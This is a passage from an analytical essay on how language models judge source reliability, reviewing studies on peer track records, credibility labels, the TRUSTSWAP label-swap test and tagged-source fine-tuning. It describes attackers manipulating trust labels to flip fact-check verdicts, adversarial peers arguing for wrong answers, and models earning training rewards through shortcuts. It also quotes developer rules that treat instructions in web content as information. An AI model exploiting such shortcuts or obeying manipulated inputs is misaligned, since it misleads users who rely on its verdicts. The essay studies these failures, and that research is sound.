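Followers who always agree have a ratio of 1 and add nothing, however many there are. A follower who endorses 90% of the guru's true claims but only 60% of his false ones has a ratio of 1.5, the same as an independent witness who is right 60% of the time. So a second source can be useful without being fully independent, as long as it can catch some of the first one's mistakes.

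This is a good argument for showing where information came from, but names are an imperfect way to do it. Ten newspapers that print the same news agency's report have ten different names. One person can also post under ten accounts, which is easy where anyone can take a new name at any time, as in Friedman and Resnick's model. The names then make one witness look like ten, which could be worse than showing no names, although repetition alone can also sway a language model. Readers can also detect some copying without names, such as when several reports share an odd phrase or a mistake.

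Five AI agents with different names and roles may all run on the same model and share its mistakes. The useful label for judging their independence would be the underlying model, and perhaps the documents each agent read.

### Teaching a model to use a track record

Dawid and Skene's procedure runs outside the model. In *Epistemic Context Learning*, Zhou, Song and colleagues (2026) tested whether a language model can learn to use other agents' track records itself. They changed both the model's training and its prompts.

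They began with two small models, Qwen 2.5-3B and Llama 3.2-3B, and trained them by reinforcement learning with a reward only for the correct final answer. Each prompt contained a mathematics or coding question, two peers' answers to it, and the same peers' answers to five earlier questions. One peer had always been right and the other always wrong. After training, the researchers swapped the peers' reliability on the current question only, so that the peer with the perfect record gave a wrong answer and the other gave the right one. A model that trusted the record should have followed the first peer into error. In another test, both peers gave wrong answers. When the peers' reasoning was visible, accuracy was as follows:

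| Model and subject | Usual peers | Reliability swapped | Both peers wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, mathematics | 86.5% | 81.1% | 48.7% |
| Llama, mathematics | 86.5% | 83.8% | 32.4% |
| Qwen, coding | 86.5% | 89.2% | 32.4% |
| Llama, coding | 83.8% | 85.1% | 20.3% |

The swap made little difference, so the models had barely learned to use the history. When they saw the peers' answers without the reasoning, the swap lowered accuracy by 8 to 11 points in three cases and raised it by 8 points in the fourth.

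The models apparently chose between the peers by judging their current arguments, which someone who favours content-based trust might welcome, but the last column shows that they checked those arguments poorly. Qwen scored 63.5% on coding when trained and tested without peers, about twice its score with two wrong peers.

### A profile built from history alone

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages, a method they call Epistemic Context Learning. In the first stage, the model receives only the history and writes a profile of the peers. In the second, it receives this profile, the current question and the current answers, but not the history. During training, the model earns a reward for naming the reliable peer in the first stage and another for answering correctly in the second.

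It was important to hide the current question during the first stage, while the model read the peers' track records. When Zhou and colleagues added the reward for naming the reliable peer to ordinary one-stage training, Qwen's accuracy with bare answers fell from 73.0% to 62.2% in mathematics and from 75.7% to 55.4% in coding. They explain that the model could earn this reward by guessing from the current answers which peer was reliable, without using the history. With two stages and both rewards, accuracy rose to 81.1% in mathematics and 89.2% in coding.

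The history contains the earlier questions and each peer's answers, but doesn't mark which answers were correct, so the model has to work out who was right. In one example, the peers are asked when spring begins in the United States, and Jack chooses 1 April, Mary 21 April, Tony 21 May and George 21 March. A model that knows the date can count this answer in George's favour. Reputation-based trust here depends on judging the content of earlier answers, and it helps when the earlier questions are easier to check than the current one.

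The small models often misjudged the peers' track records when the earlier questions were also hard. In the main experiments, with four peers, Qwen 3-4B and Qwen 3-8B identified the reliable peer at least 82% of the time on MMLU-Pro, a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. On the harder science questions of GPQA, they did so only 40% to 53% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. Larger models identified the reliable peer at least 85% of the time on both tests.

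The names were in effect pseudonyms, because the researchers chose the reliable peer at random for each question. "Jack" might be right throughout one history and wrong throughout the next. These models had to judge the record again for each question, unlike models that learn in fine-tuning to believe text with a certain random tag.

### Gains and losses

The main experiments had two settings. In the natural setting, Gemini 3 Flash was the strong peer, and three much weaker models answered as best they could. In the adversarial setting, all four peers were the same Qwen model. One argued for the correct answer, and the other three argued confidently for wrong ones. The next table compares Epistemic Context Learning with training on the same peers' current answers and reasoning but no history. It covers the only two models that Zhou and colleagues trained in these experiments:

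| Model and test | Natural: without history → with it | Adversarial: without history → with it |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B, MMLU-Pro | 78.9% → 84.4% | 78.9% → 90.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B, MMLU-Pro | 71.1% → 76.7% | 71.1% → 82.2% |
| Qwen 3-4B, GPQA | 82.5% → 77.5% | 62.5% → 70.0% |
| Qwen 3-8B, GPQA | 77.5% → 77.5% | 50.0% → 52.5% |

When the models saw only the peers' answers, the gains were 3 to 28 points in the natural setting and 5 to 20 in the adversarial one. History seems to help most when the current arguments are missing or deliberately misleading. But the test sets had only 90 MMLU-Pro questions and 40 GPQA questions, so a 5-point change on GPQA is a difference of two questions.

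Much of the benefit came from the two-stage prompt rather than from training. In the adversarial setting with reasoning, Qwen 3-4B scored 90.0% on MMLU-Pro with or without training, and Qwen 3-8B scored 82.2% either way. Training helped on GPQA, where it raised the two models' scores by 12.5 and 5 points.

Larger models received only the prompts. In the adversarial setting, Gemini 3 Flash's score on MMLU-Pro rose from 87.8% to 98.9% when it could see the peers' reasoning and history. In the natural setting, its score rose little on MMLU-Pro and fell from 92.5% to 85.0% on GPQA. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the model had little to learn from the strong peer, which was another copy of Gemini 3 Flash. This fits the point about witnesses, since a second copy of a model adds little new evidence even if its record is excellent.

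The researchers then repeated the swap, and this time the models followed the record. With bare answers on MMLU-Pro, Gemini 3 Flash fell from 96.7% to 46.7% in the version where it wrote a free-form profile. On GPQA, in the version where it had to name the most reliable peer, it fell from 97.5% to 35.0%. The trained models' scores fell too. Qwen 3-4B, for example, dropped from 90.0% to 65.6% on MMLU-Pro with reasoning visible, but GPT-5-mini lost less than 7 points on that test.

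Zhou and colleagues count these losses as evidence that the method works, because they show that the models use the history. Trusting a peer with five right answers out of five over one with none is sensible, even if it occasionally leads to errors. But Gemini 3 Flash scored 85.6% on MMLU-Pro with no peers at all. When the trusted peer was wrong, the model must have given up many answers that it could have found by itself, because it had started relying on the peer's record instead of checking the content.

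One remedy is to have the model work out its own answer first and add that to the second stage. Zhou and colleagues tried this on GPQA with all four peers wrong. With bare answers, Gemini 3 Flash's accuracy rose from 35% to 55%, still below the 72.5% it scored without any history. With reasoning, its accuracy rose from 50% to 70%, above the 62.5% it scored without any history.

These experiments also made the track records unusually easy to read. In the adversarial setting, one peer was always right in the history and the others were always wrong, so even two past questions were enough to produce gains. Real sources differ less. If one source is right 80% of the time and another 60%, then after five questions the better one will be ahead only about 64% of the time, tied 21% of the time, and behind 14% of the time. This assumes the reader grades every past answer correctly, which the small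 models could not do on GPQA.

### Training on reliability labels

A developer can also give the model a reliability rating directly and skip the history. Pan, Cao and colleagues (2024) describe an early version of this approach in *Not All Contexts Are Equal*. They found that simply adding "high", "medium" or "low" credibility labels to documents in the prompt had limited and uneven effects, so they fine-tuned models to use such labels, a method they call credibility-aware generation.

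Their training set had about 15,000 examples, each with a question and several documents labeled for credibility. GPT-3.5 received the correct answer and wrote an explanation that referred to both the documents' content and their credibility. The models learned to produce these explanations. A search program assigned the training labels according to how well each document matched the question, so the labels did not measure the reliability of the sources.

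The models nevertheless used labels based on source reliability when a test included them. Three of every four articles in the test were fake news written by a language model. These had a low source rating, while the real articles, from reputable news sites, had a high one. LLaMA-2-7B answered 17.9% of the questions correctly without labels and 21.3% with labels in the prompt. After credibility training, it answered 44.2% correctly.

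Learning to use labels accounts for only part of that improvement. Pan and colleagues also fine-tuned the same model on the same kind of data without credibility labels or explanations, and it scored 38.3% when the test prompt included labels. The credibility training therefore added about 6 points, and the explanations may account for some of them. The source ratings in this test also separated real news from fake perfectly, so a model could do well by following the labels blindly, as with the LOW labels in Su and colleagues' data.

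*CrAM* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2024) applies credibility scores without training the model or relying on it to understand a label. The method adjusts the model's attention heads, which control how much each part of a text influences the processing of the rest. It first uses 100 sample questions to find the heads most responsible for carrying a false document's claim into the answer. When the model answers new questions, the method reduces these heads' attention to each document according to that document's score.

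Given four genuine documents and one false one, Llama3-8B answered 36.8% of questions correctly on TriviaQA, a trivia test. Putting the correct credibility scores in the prompt raised this to 53.5%, and CrAM raised it to 64.4%. When GPT-3.5 assigned the scores instead, CrAM reached 62.2%, while removing low-scoring documents reached 57.7%. Imperfect scores reduced accuracy more for Llama2-13B on Natural Questions, a set of real search queries, where CrAM's accuracy fell from 33.6% with ideal scores to 25.1% with GPT-3.5's.

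CrAM also outperformed a 13-billion-parameter model trained with Pan and colleagues' method when both had ideal scores. But CrAM rescales the scores so that the lowest-rated document gets a weight of zero in the selected heads. The document then has no influence through those heads, however good its evidence is, so any error in the scores is harmful.

The scores therefore have to come from somewhere trustworthy. *CrEst* (2025) addresses this with weak supervision, which replaces hand-made ratings with imperfect signals that are easier to collect. Su and colleagues' label-swap training addresses the other part of the problem by trying to stop a model's verdict from depending on the label at all.

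## The case for letting the source change confidence but not the answer

In September 2026, Su and colleagues proposed that automated fact-checkers should base their verdicts on the evidence text, and use reliability labels only to set their confidence and decide whether to request more evidence.

Su and colleagues give two reasons for basing the verdict on the text rather than the source. First, source labels come from whoever built the fact-checker and aren't part of the evidence, so they can be wrong, out of date or altered by an attacker. Second, the model can still express doubt about a source by lowering its confidence or requesting more evidence, so they argue that leaving the source out of the verdict loses no information.

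Their own labels show how crude such ratings can be. A hand-made list of about 150 websites rates peer-reviewed journals, government sites and news agencies HIGH, mainstream news MEDIUM, and tabloids and social media LOW. For other sites, the researchers use ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, a service that grades news outlets. Every page on a site gets the same label, so a pastor's Facebook post announcing a service at their own church is rated LOW.

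### Three outputs, measured separately

To test the rule, Su and colleagues built TRUSTSWAP. A model receives a claim and several evidence texts, each with its website and a label of HIGH, MEDIUM, LOW or UNKNOWN. It gives a verdict ("supports", "refutes" or "not enough information"), a confidence between 0 and 1, and a yes or no on whether it needs more evidence. The researchers then change the labels in one of three ways and run the model again on the same texts:

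- **Swap:** HIGH becomes LOW, and LOW becomes HIGH.
- **Lower:** HIGH becomes MEDIUM, and MEDIUM becomes LOW.
- **Remove:** every label becomes UNKNOWN.

Measuring the verdict, confidence and search separately shows when a model interprets the labels correctly but the labels affect the wrong output. In the earlier example about ICE and gang members, the verdict changed along with confidence and search.

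The test uses 1,584 claims from three collections. AVeriTeC has 984 real-world claims with evidence from the web, CONFACT has 400 claims whose sources often conflict, and SciFact has 200 claims with evidence from scientific abstracts. Su and colleagues ran each collection with two prompts, a plain one that only explains the labels and one that also states the rule. Their main setting is AVeriTeC with the plain prompt. The flip rate is the share of cases in which the verdict changed, counting only cases where the model's confidence was at least 0.7 before or after the change.

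The researchers tested five models. Four were the 4-billion and 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 models, each before and after they trained it with reinforcement learning. The fifth was Veri-R1, a smaller fact-checker that another team had trained with reinforcement learning.

All five models adjusted their confidence and search sensibly in response to the labels. In the main setting, when a swap lowered the ratings, the reinforcement-trained 4B model's confidence fell by 7.3 points and its requests for more evidence rose by 6.7 points. When a swap raised the ratings, both moved about 6 points the other way. Across all models, collections and prompts, confidence and search each moved in the intended direction in 49 of 50 comparisons. The exception was Veri-R1 on a group of only ten claims.

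But the swap also changed verdicts. The next table separates reversals (changes between "supports" and "refutes") from what Su and colleagues call abstention flips (changes to or from "not enough information"). The figures are for the main setting, and the parts don't always add up exactly because of rounding.

| Model | Flip rate | Reversals | Abstention flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 7.6% | 1.2% | 6.4% |
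| Qwen3-4B after reinforcement learning | 8.9% | 1.9% | 7.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 10.5% | 4.2% | 6.3% |
| Qwen3-8B after reinforcement learning | 15.0% | 2.6% | 12.5% |
| Veri-R1 | 20.3% | 2.6% | 17.7% |

Many of the abstention flips look like ordinary caution. In the reinforcement-trained 4B model, 73% of these flips were to "not enough information", and 95% of those happened when the swap lowered the ratings.

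Reversals are harder to justify. Su and colleagues point out that 74% of this model's reversals came from evidence sets with HIGH sources and no LOW ones. The swap lowers all the HIGH sources in such a set together, so they argue that weighing sources by reliability could not explain a change from "supports" to "refutes".

This argument has a gap because these sets can also contain MEDIUM sources, whose labels the swap doesn't change. If a HIGH source supports a claim and a MEDIUM source contradicts it, the swap leaves the contradicting source rated higher, and a careful reader might well change their verdict. Su and colleagues don't report how many reversals were of this kind. SciFact is a cleaner test because its evidence is all scientific abstracts, which presumably had the same rating. With the plain prompt, the five models reversed between 0% and 4.8% of their confident verdicts on SciFact.

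### What reinforcement learning changed

Reinforcement learning affected the two Qwen models differently. It raised the 8B model's flip rate from 10.5% to 15.0% in the main setting, and raised it in every other setting. For the 4B model, the change ranged from a fall of 1.5 points to a rise of 1.3 points. The reward covered the answer's format, the correctness of the verdict and the citing of evidence, but not the labels.

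The training data could still have taught the models to rely on labels, because "refutes" was the correct verdict for every claim with a LOW source. A model wrote eight answers to each claim, and training made those with above-average rewards more likely, even if the model had based them on the label alone.

However, a model that had learned "LOW means refutes" should reverse more verdicts when HIGH labels become LOW. The 8B model's reversals instead fell from 4.2% to 2.6%, and abstention flips accounted for the whole increase in its flip rate. The model had also become more hesitant overall, answering "not enough information" for 26% of claims, up from 16%. That may have left more of its verdicts close enough to the borderline for a label to change them. Su and colleagues didn't test the cause, but they suggest training on data in which labels and verdicts are uncorrelated.

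The effect of stating the rule in the prompt is also hard to interpret. The second prompt includes the instruction "Do not let the trust label flip the verdict", yet flips were more common with this prompt in 14 of 15 combinations of model and collection. But the prompt also discourages verdicts based only on low-rated sources, and the test counts the resulting abstentions as errors. In the main collection, the second prompt made reversals rarer in three of the four Qwen models but more than doubled them in Veri-R1. This prompt therefore failed, but one with the rule alone might do better.

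### Training on both versions of a claim

Su and colleagues' remedy, which they call trust-swap augmentation, is to train on each claim with both the original and swapped website ratings. Both versions have the same correct verdict, because changing a website's rating changes neither the evidence text nor the truth of the claim.

Suppose ten refuted claims have LOW sources and ten supported claims have HIGH ones. A model that answers "refutes" whenever it sees LOW, and "supports" otherwise, is right every time. If we add a copy of each claim with its source label swapped, LOW appears on ten refuted claims and ten supported ones, so the same strategy is right only half the time. The model then has to find another way to earn the reward, such as reading the evidence. The training doesn't constrain confidence or search, so both can still change with the labels.

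At 4B, the flip rate fell in five of the six settings, and four of the falls were statistically detectable:

| Collection and prompt | Ordinary training | With swapped copies | Detectable difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AVeriTeC, plain | 8.9% | 7.8% | Yes |
| AVeriTeC, rule stated | 20.0% | 18.5% | Yes |
| SciFact, plain | 3.8% | 3.2% | No |
| SciFact, rule stated | 10.1% | 10.5% | No |
| CONFACT, plain | 4.4% | 2.9% | Yes |
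| CONFACT, rule stated | 8.2% | 6.6% | Yes |

Accuracy stayed the same or rose slightly, and the labels still affected confidence and search about as much as before. The benefit also carried over to a change not used in training. When the researchers removed all the labels, 6.5% of confident verdicts changed, compared with 7.9% after ordinary training.

These gains are modest and rest on three training runs, compared with five for ordinary training. Su and colleagues also did not correct for testing many differences at once. In the main setting, only abstention flips fell, while reversals stayed at 1.9%. Of the 29 claims whose verdict flipped in at least four of the five ordinary runs, 23 still flipped in all three runs with swapped copies. The method seems to have steadied borderline verdicts without removing the strongest dependence on labels.

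Rewarding the desired behaviour directly worked no better. One reward encouraged the model to match its confidence and search requests to the reliability of the sources. Another gave a bonus when the model's verdicts on both versions of a claim were correct and a penalty when they differed. Neither reward alone detectably reduced the flip rate in the main setting.

Trust-swap augmentation had no detectable effect on the 8B model in any setting. The flip rate in the main setting was 14.7% with it and 15.0% without it, and reversals rose by 0.4 points. This doesn't prove that the method fails on larger models, because the swapped copies may have had too little influence. Su and colleagues made the 8B model's training updates four times smaller because larger ones had made training unstable, but they kept the same 25 training steps. A run of that length on the 4B model cost only about $15, so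 longer runs should be affordable.

The training data also contained a shortcut that swapping labels can't remove. The correct verdict was "refutes" for all 211 training claims from CONFACT and, judging by the overall proportions of verdicts, for none of the 100 from SciFact. A model could therefore have learned to answer "refutes" whenever the evidence did not look like a scientific abstract. Training data with all three verdicts in each collection would better test whether the swapped copies make a model read the evidence.

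### When the text is only testimony

The rule is easiest to defend when readers can judge the evidence by reading it. But ICE's two figures, 5,396 and 5,872, contain nothing a reader could use to check them, so the reader has only ICE's word for them. If the same numbers came from an anonymous blog, "not enough information" would be a sensible verdict.

Suppose a fact-checker answers "supports" when a claim is at least 70% likely to be true, "refutes" when it is at most 30% likely, and "not enough information" in between. If the claim starts at even odds, a report that it is true from a source that is right 80% of the time makes it 80% likely, so the verdict is "supports". The same report from a source that is right 55% of the time makes it 55% likely, so the verdict should be "not enough information". If the verdict expresses how likely the claim is, it must sometimes change when the source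 is less reliable.

Su and colleagues could reply that the verdict and the confidence score measure different things. Their plain prompt has the model judge whether the evidence supports the claim, which could mean judging whether the claim would be true if the evidence were accurate. The source label is irrelevant to that judgment. The confidence score can then express how likely the claim is, given doubts about the source. On this reading, a user who sees "supports" with a confidence of 0.4 learns that the documents back the claim but may be unreliable. "Not enough information" is less informative, because it could also mean that the documents never mention the claim.

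This reply works only if users understand that the two outputs answer different questions. It also runs into trouble when sources conflict. Suppose one website reports that an agency removed 5,000 people, another says 50, and neither gives any supporting detail. The model can't judge the claim by assuming both reports are accurate, because they contradict each other. If the first site is right 80% of the time and the second 60%, a reader who starts from even odds should think the larger figure 73% likely. If the sites' reliability were swapped, the reader should think it 27% likely. With the same thresholds, the verdict should reverse, yet trust-swap augmentation rewards the model for giving the same verdict in both cases.

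Unreliable labels deserve less weight. If each label in this example were wrong a quarter of the time, independently of the other, the two probabilities would move to about 62% and 38%. Both verdicts would then be "not enough information", so swapping the labels would no longer change the answer. Su and colleagues' worry about bad labels can justify a fixed verdict in close cases like this one, but not when the labels are accurate and the sources differ greatly.

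A better reason to ignore the labels is that an attacker might control them. But labels controlled by an attacker provide no evidence, so they shouldn't affect confidence either. In the ICE example, changing the labels reduced the model's confidence from 0.95 to 0.5 or less. If a website publishes only verdicts with a confidence above 0.7, the attacker can keep this verdict from being published without changing the verdict itself.

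Earlier experiments show drawbacks to both forbidding and allowing a source to change the answer. In Pan and colleagues' test, source ratings helped a model choose between real and fake articles, but a strict version of Su and colleagues' rule would forbid using the ratings this way. Epistemic Context Learning showed that models can follow a peer with a perfect record even when that peer is wrong.

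Su and colleagues accept that other rules are defensible, including a weaker version of their own that lets a model abstain when it has only low-rated sources and counts only reversals as errors. They suggest this version for systems that pass abstentions to human fact-checkers, and recommend the strict rule when a system publishes its verdicts directly or someone could manipulate the labels. The weaker version handles the case of a single unreliable witness, but it still forbids reversals, which can be justified when two witnesses conflict.

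The best response to doubtful testimony is often to look for a better source, and both versions of the rule encourage this. But Su and colleagues only recorded the model's requests for more evidence and never ran a second search, so their experiments can't show whether the extra evidence would have corrected the verdicts.

### The developers' own rules

Anthropic and OpenAI have each published a description of how they want their models to behave. Both descriptions distinguish between obeying an instruction and believing a claim. An instruction's authority should depend on who gives it, but a claim can be true even if it comes from someone with no authority over the model.

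Anthropic's *Claude’s Constitution* (2026) counts web pages, documents and software tool outputs as "conversational inputs". It says Claude can trust a well-established programming tool unless there is clear evidence of a fault, but should show "appropriate skepticism toward content from low-quality or unreliable websites". Claude should treat any instructions in such material "as information rather than as commands", so a website's good reputation can be a good reason to believe its content but not to follow its instructions.

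This is closer to showing the source than to Su and colleagues' rule, because Anthropic does not limit the effect of scepticism about a source to Claude's confidence. If Claude found the ICE figures on an unreliable website, it could lower its confidence, decline to give a verdict, or both.

A source's status does not settle the matter either. In the honesty section of *Claude's Constitution*, Askell and Carlsmith ask for calibrated uncertainty based on "evidence and sound reasoning", even when this is "in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies". They also write that people's trust in doctors, encyclopedias or AI "needs to be suitably sensitive to" how reliable those sources are. The Bayesian calculation requires the same sensitivity from any reader.

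The constitution does not say how much weight to give each kind of source. It mentions "how to evaluate and weight search results with differing levels of reliability" as a possible subject for separate guidelines, and Anthropic may use some of those guidelines in training without publishing them widely.

OpenAI's equivalent is the Model Spec, last revised on 29 October 2026. Its rules for instructions form a "chain of command", which OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* calls "a framework for deciding which instructions should apply in a given situation". The 2024 Spec, quoted in *On OpenAI’s Model Spec*, assumed that quoted text and tool outputs contained "untrusted data" and treated any instructions in them as information only. In October 2025, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the company clarified that tool outputs may sometimes have "implicit authority" if this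 fits what the user wants and avoids unintended side effects. These rules cover which instructions a model should follow, not which claims it should believe.

The October 2026 revision puts more emphasis on judgement. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that models need to "exercise good judgment in situations their instructions don't explicitly address". A new subsection called "consider context carefully" explains how conversations, memories and other evidence should inform a model's understanding of what people intend and prefer, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Working out what a user wants is a different task from deciding which of two websites is right about a fact.

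The revised Spec's value of honesty and transparency is closer to Su and colleagues' idea. Newsroom America summarises it as being truthful about what the model "knows, does and is uncertain about". A model that answers "supports" but reports low confidence would meet that standard, and so would one that explains why it declines to answer. The revision may not change much in practice, since Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (2026) found the new version "philosophically and practically similar" to the old one.

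Both documents describe intended behaviour, but a model may behave differently, even though Anthropic uses its constitution in training. Askell and Carlsmith acknowledge that Claude "might not always reflect the constitution's ideals". OpenAI writes that its models in use "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec" (quoted in Cornelißen, 2026, *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*).

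## What models learn about sources from tagged training documents

Su and colleagues trained their models on reliability ratings that people had chosen. Ordinary training text contains few such ratings, but some sources agree with the rest of the text more often than others do. A model could learn this pattern and then learn more from a new encyclopedia article than from a new post on an anonymous message board, even if nobody had told it which to trust.

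Two research groups tested this idea in 2023 by fine-tuning models on text with invented source labels. The models are old, but these experiments are still the most direct evidence of how showing a source during training changes what a model learns to trust.

### Two tags and two rounds of training

In *Implicit meta-learning may lead language models to trust more reliable sources*, Krasheninnikov, Krasheninnikov and colleagues (2024) used Pythia-2.8B, a small open language model, and facts about 4,000 famous people. They replaced most of the names with aliases. Each alias was a random string, such as "xyz", that always stood for the same person.

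The model trained on two kinds of documents. Some contained questions and answers that gave facts about an alias, for example that xyz was a queen. Others contained definitions that named the person behind an alias, as in "qwerty xyz Cleopatra", where "qwerty" is a tag, six random characters in place of a word like "define".

Every definition had one of two tags. In the first round of training, definitions with the unreliable tag were always false, while those with the reliable tag were always true, so the answers about the alias matched the person it named. The second round had only definitions, for new aliases and new people, so the tag was the only clue to whether a definition was true.

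No alias appears in both rounds, so only the tags carry over. If "qwerty" is the reliable tag and "zxcvbn" the unreliable one, the experiment goes like this:

| | Reliable tag | Unreliable tag |
|---|---|---|
| First round: definition | qwerty xyz Cleopatra | zxcvbn abc Socrates |
| First round: answers | xyz was a queen (fits) | abc lived in the UK (doesn't fit) |
| Second round: definition | qwerty bgn Darwin | zxcvbn qwe Curie |
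| Test: what did this person do? | Scientist | King |

If the model had accepted that qwe was Marie Curie, it would have answered "scientist" in the last column too. In the real tests, the model's answers fitted the new definitions more often when those definitions had the reliable tag. In the paper's terms, the model internalised them more, meaning it treated them as true when answering related questions.

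Krasheninnikov and colleagues call this implicit meta-learning. The model learned how to learn through ordinary training, and nothing in the second round rewarded it for preferring one tag. The effect was small but consistent across 20 runs, each with new random tags and aliases. It was larger when the researchers asked the model directly for the name behind an alias.

The model had learned to predict the text of both kinds of definition equally well, so the tag affected how much the model used a definition, not how well it had memorised the text. The unreliable source still had some effect, since in the first round the model did slightly worse on aliases with false definitions than on aliases with no definition.

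The test questions contained no tags, so the tags could affect the answers only through what the model had already learned.

In another version, the researchers put each definition directly before the question, in both training and testing. The model learned to use definitions with the reliable tag and ignore the others. Because the model only had to read the definition in front of it, this version does not show how a source affects what a model remembers.

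### When the tag outweighs the evidence

In the main experiment, the tags always showed correctly whether a definition was true. Krasheninnikov and colleagues then made the tags less reliable by adding some false definitions with the reliable tag and the same share of true ones with the unreliable tag.

When each tag was right half the time, the model treated them alike. It relied on consistency instead, internalising a definition more if the answers about that alias fitted it. As the tags predicted more accurately whether a definition was true, the model distinguished between them more. When one tag was right 95% of the time and the other 5%, the tag mattered more than consistency, and the model internalised false definitions with the reliable tag more than true definitions with the unreliable one.

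For example, suppose a statement with the usually reliable tag identifies one alias as Cleopatra, but the answers for that alias describe a man from the 19th century. A statement with the usually unreliable tag identifies another alias as Napoleon, and every answer fits. The training data includes five answers for each alias, so a careful reader would accept Napoleon and reject Cleopatra, but the model leaned toward accepting Cleopatra and rejecting Napoleon.

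People who want to hide sources worry about this. The tag had become a shortcut, and it outweighed better evidence in the training data. The tag also changed the model's answers, which Su and colleagues' rule would forbid.

But the same habit is useful in the second round, where the model has no answers to check a definition against. If a tag has been right 95% of the time, the odds are 19 to 1 that its next definition is true, and for the other tag the odds are 19 to 1 that it is false. A reader who can't see the tags doesn't have this information.

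In this experiment, the condition with uninformative tags comes closest to hiding the sources. There the model relied on content only to a limited extent, because the definitions contain no arguments and it could only compare them with other things it had read. It also never identified the person behind an alias with a false definition, although the few rough facts it had, such as a century and a region, may not have been enough to identify anyone.

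Going by consistency is also not the same as going by truth. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, trained small models from scratch on mathematics problems that each appeared once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one. There were no source labels. Krestnikov measured how much of the probability went to the correct solution:

**share = probability of the correct solution ÷ (probability of the correct solution + total probability of all the possible wrong ones)**

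A model that copied the frequencies in its training data would score 50%. When the errors were random, a model with 86 million parameters scored 59.0%, and smaller models showed no preference for the truth. When the errors all followed one false rule, even the largest model scored only 48.8%, or 49.3% when the solutions were equally long. In a separate test on models with 418 million to 3.08 billion parameters, scores fell from about 55% to 43% when the model could learn which wrong answer the data would give.

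In another set of problems, the correct solution had a 55.6% share against one false rule, so consistent errors don't always prevail. Still, a model trained without source labels has little protection against a source whose mistakes are consistent with each other. A label could help the model separate that source's claims from others, but only if the source had a bad record. Krasheninnikov and colleagues warn that sources promoting a widespread conspiracy theory could have a good record, because so many other documents would agree with them.

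### Two news sources that disagree

In *Taken out of context*, Berglund, Stickland and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned the 175-billion-parameter GPT-3 on descriptions of 60 invented chatbots. Two sources, "TechNews" and "BusinessNews", gave conflicting descriptions of what each chatbot did.

For 40 of the chatbots, the training data also included descriptions with no news source attached, each matching one of the two accounts. TechNews's reliability was the share of these descriptions that matched its account, and the rest matched BusinessNews's. The researchers then asked the model what the other 20 chatbots did. The model had seen only the two conflicting accounts of these chatbots.

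| Reliability of TechNews | Reliability of BusinessNews | Answers that followed TechNews |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 60% |
| 75% | 25% | 92% |
| 90% | 10% | 100% |
| 100% | 0% | 98% |

These results are averages over five training runs. When TechNews was right 75% of the time, the model followed it almost every time rather than three times in four. This is the best policy for a reader who must give a single answer and knows nothing else about the chatbots, although it will be wrong a quarter of the time.

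The model followed TechNews 60% of the time when neither source was more reliable, possibly because a technology publication sounds like a better source on chatbots than a business one. TechNews was the more reliable source in all the other conditions, and a fairer test would have swapped the roles. But the name was the same throughout, so it can't explain the rise from 60% to 92%.

The model only had to recall what a chatbot did. Berglund and colleagues also tested whether a model would act on the more reliable source's description, for example by answering in German if that source said the chatbot did. Their early results were inconclusive.

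Together, the two experiments show that fine-tuning can give a model a form of reputation-based trust. Krasheninnikov and colleagues give better evidence that a tag changes later learning, because they split training into two rounds and used meaningless tags. Berglund and colleagues used a much larger model and made it choose between rival claims.

### How a tag could change learning

Krasheninnikov and colleagues offer two possible mechanisms, which could both be at work. One involves gradients. For each piece of training text, the gradient gives the direction in which to change the model's parameters to predict that text better. If the gradients for a definition and for a related answer point in similar directions, then learning the definition also improves the answer. For a small training step:

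**improvement on the answer ≈ step size × length of definition's gradient × length of answer's gradient × cosine of the angle between them**

The cosine is 1 if the gradients point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. If both gradients have a length of 2 and the step size is 0.01, learning the definition improves the answer by 0.012 when the cosine is 0.3 and by 0.004 when it is 0.1. The model learns the definition in both cases, but the answer improves three times as much with the higher cosine.

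After the first round, the researchers measured these gradients for second-round definitions that the model hadn't yet seen. The gradients were better aligned and longer for definitions with the reliable tag. Both differences would make the model learn more from that source. The researchers also measured the distance between the gradients and found no advantage for the reliable tag, or possibly a disadvantage, which they attribute to the difference in length.

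The reason the gradients line up is less clear. Models usually train on small batches of examples, and earlier theoretical work suggests that this favours parameters for which different batches have similar gradients. This effect should be stronger with smaller batches. As predicted, implicit meta-learning weakened as the batches grew and practically disappeared when each batch held the whole dataset. But the model's answers also got worse overall with larger batches, so the theory isn't the only possible explanation.

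The other proposed mechanism is selective retrieval. The model might store definitions with different tags in slightly different ways, then learn in the first round to retrieve only the reliable ones when it answers a question. To test this, the researchers trained a simple classifier to predict, from the model's internal activity during a question, which tag the alias's definition had carried. The classifier couldn't do this when the definitions were in the usual order. The model therefore probably doesn't recall a definition's tag and then use it to judge whether the definition is reliable. It might still retrieve only from where it stores the reliable definitions, although the classifier also couldn't detect whether an alias had a definition.

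If so, the model keeps the effect of the source but no usable record of the source itself. A developer who later learned that the "reliable" source had been wrong couldn't correct the model by telling it to distrust everything with that tag.

The effect also depended on word order, and was clear only when the person's name came last in the definition, after the tag and the alias. When the alias came after the name, the model did poorly whatever the tag, which fits an earlier finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". When the tag came last, the effect was weak or absent. This is probably because a language model learns to predict each word from the words before it, so a tag at the end can't affect how the model learns the name. If the same is true of ordinary text, a source named at the top of an article should have more influence than one cited at the end of a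 sentence.

### How far the result extends

Larger models showed more implicit meta-learning. Among the Pythia models, it was first noticeable at 1 billion parameters, partly because smaller models may not know enough about the people to notice that a definition is false. The effect also appeared in Llama 2-7B and the larger GPT-Neo models, and on a second set of questions about films, books and other creative works. The evidence from T5-3B, which has a different design, is weaker. Krasheninnikov and colleagues count it as a replication, but in their appendix they describe some of its results as barely visible or unclear.

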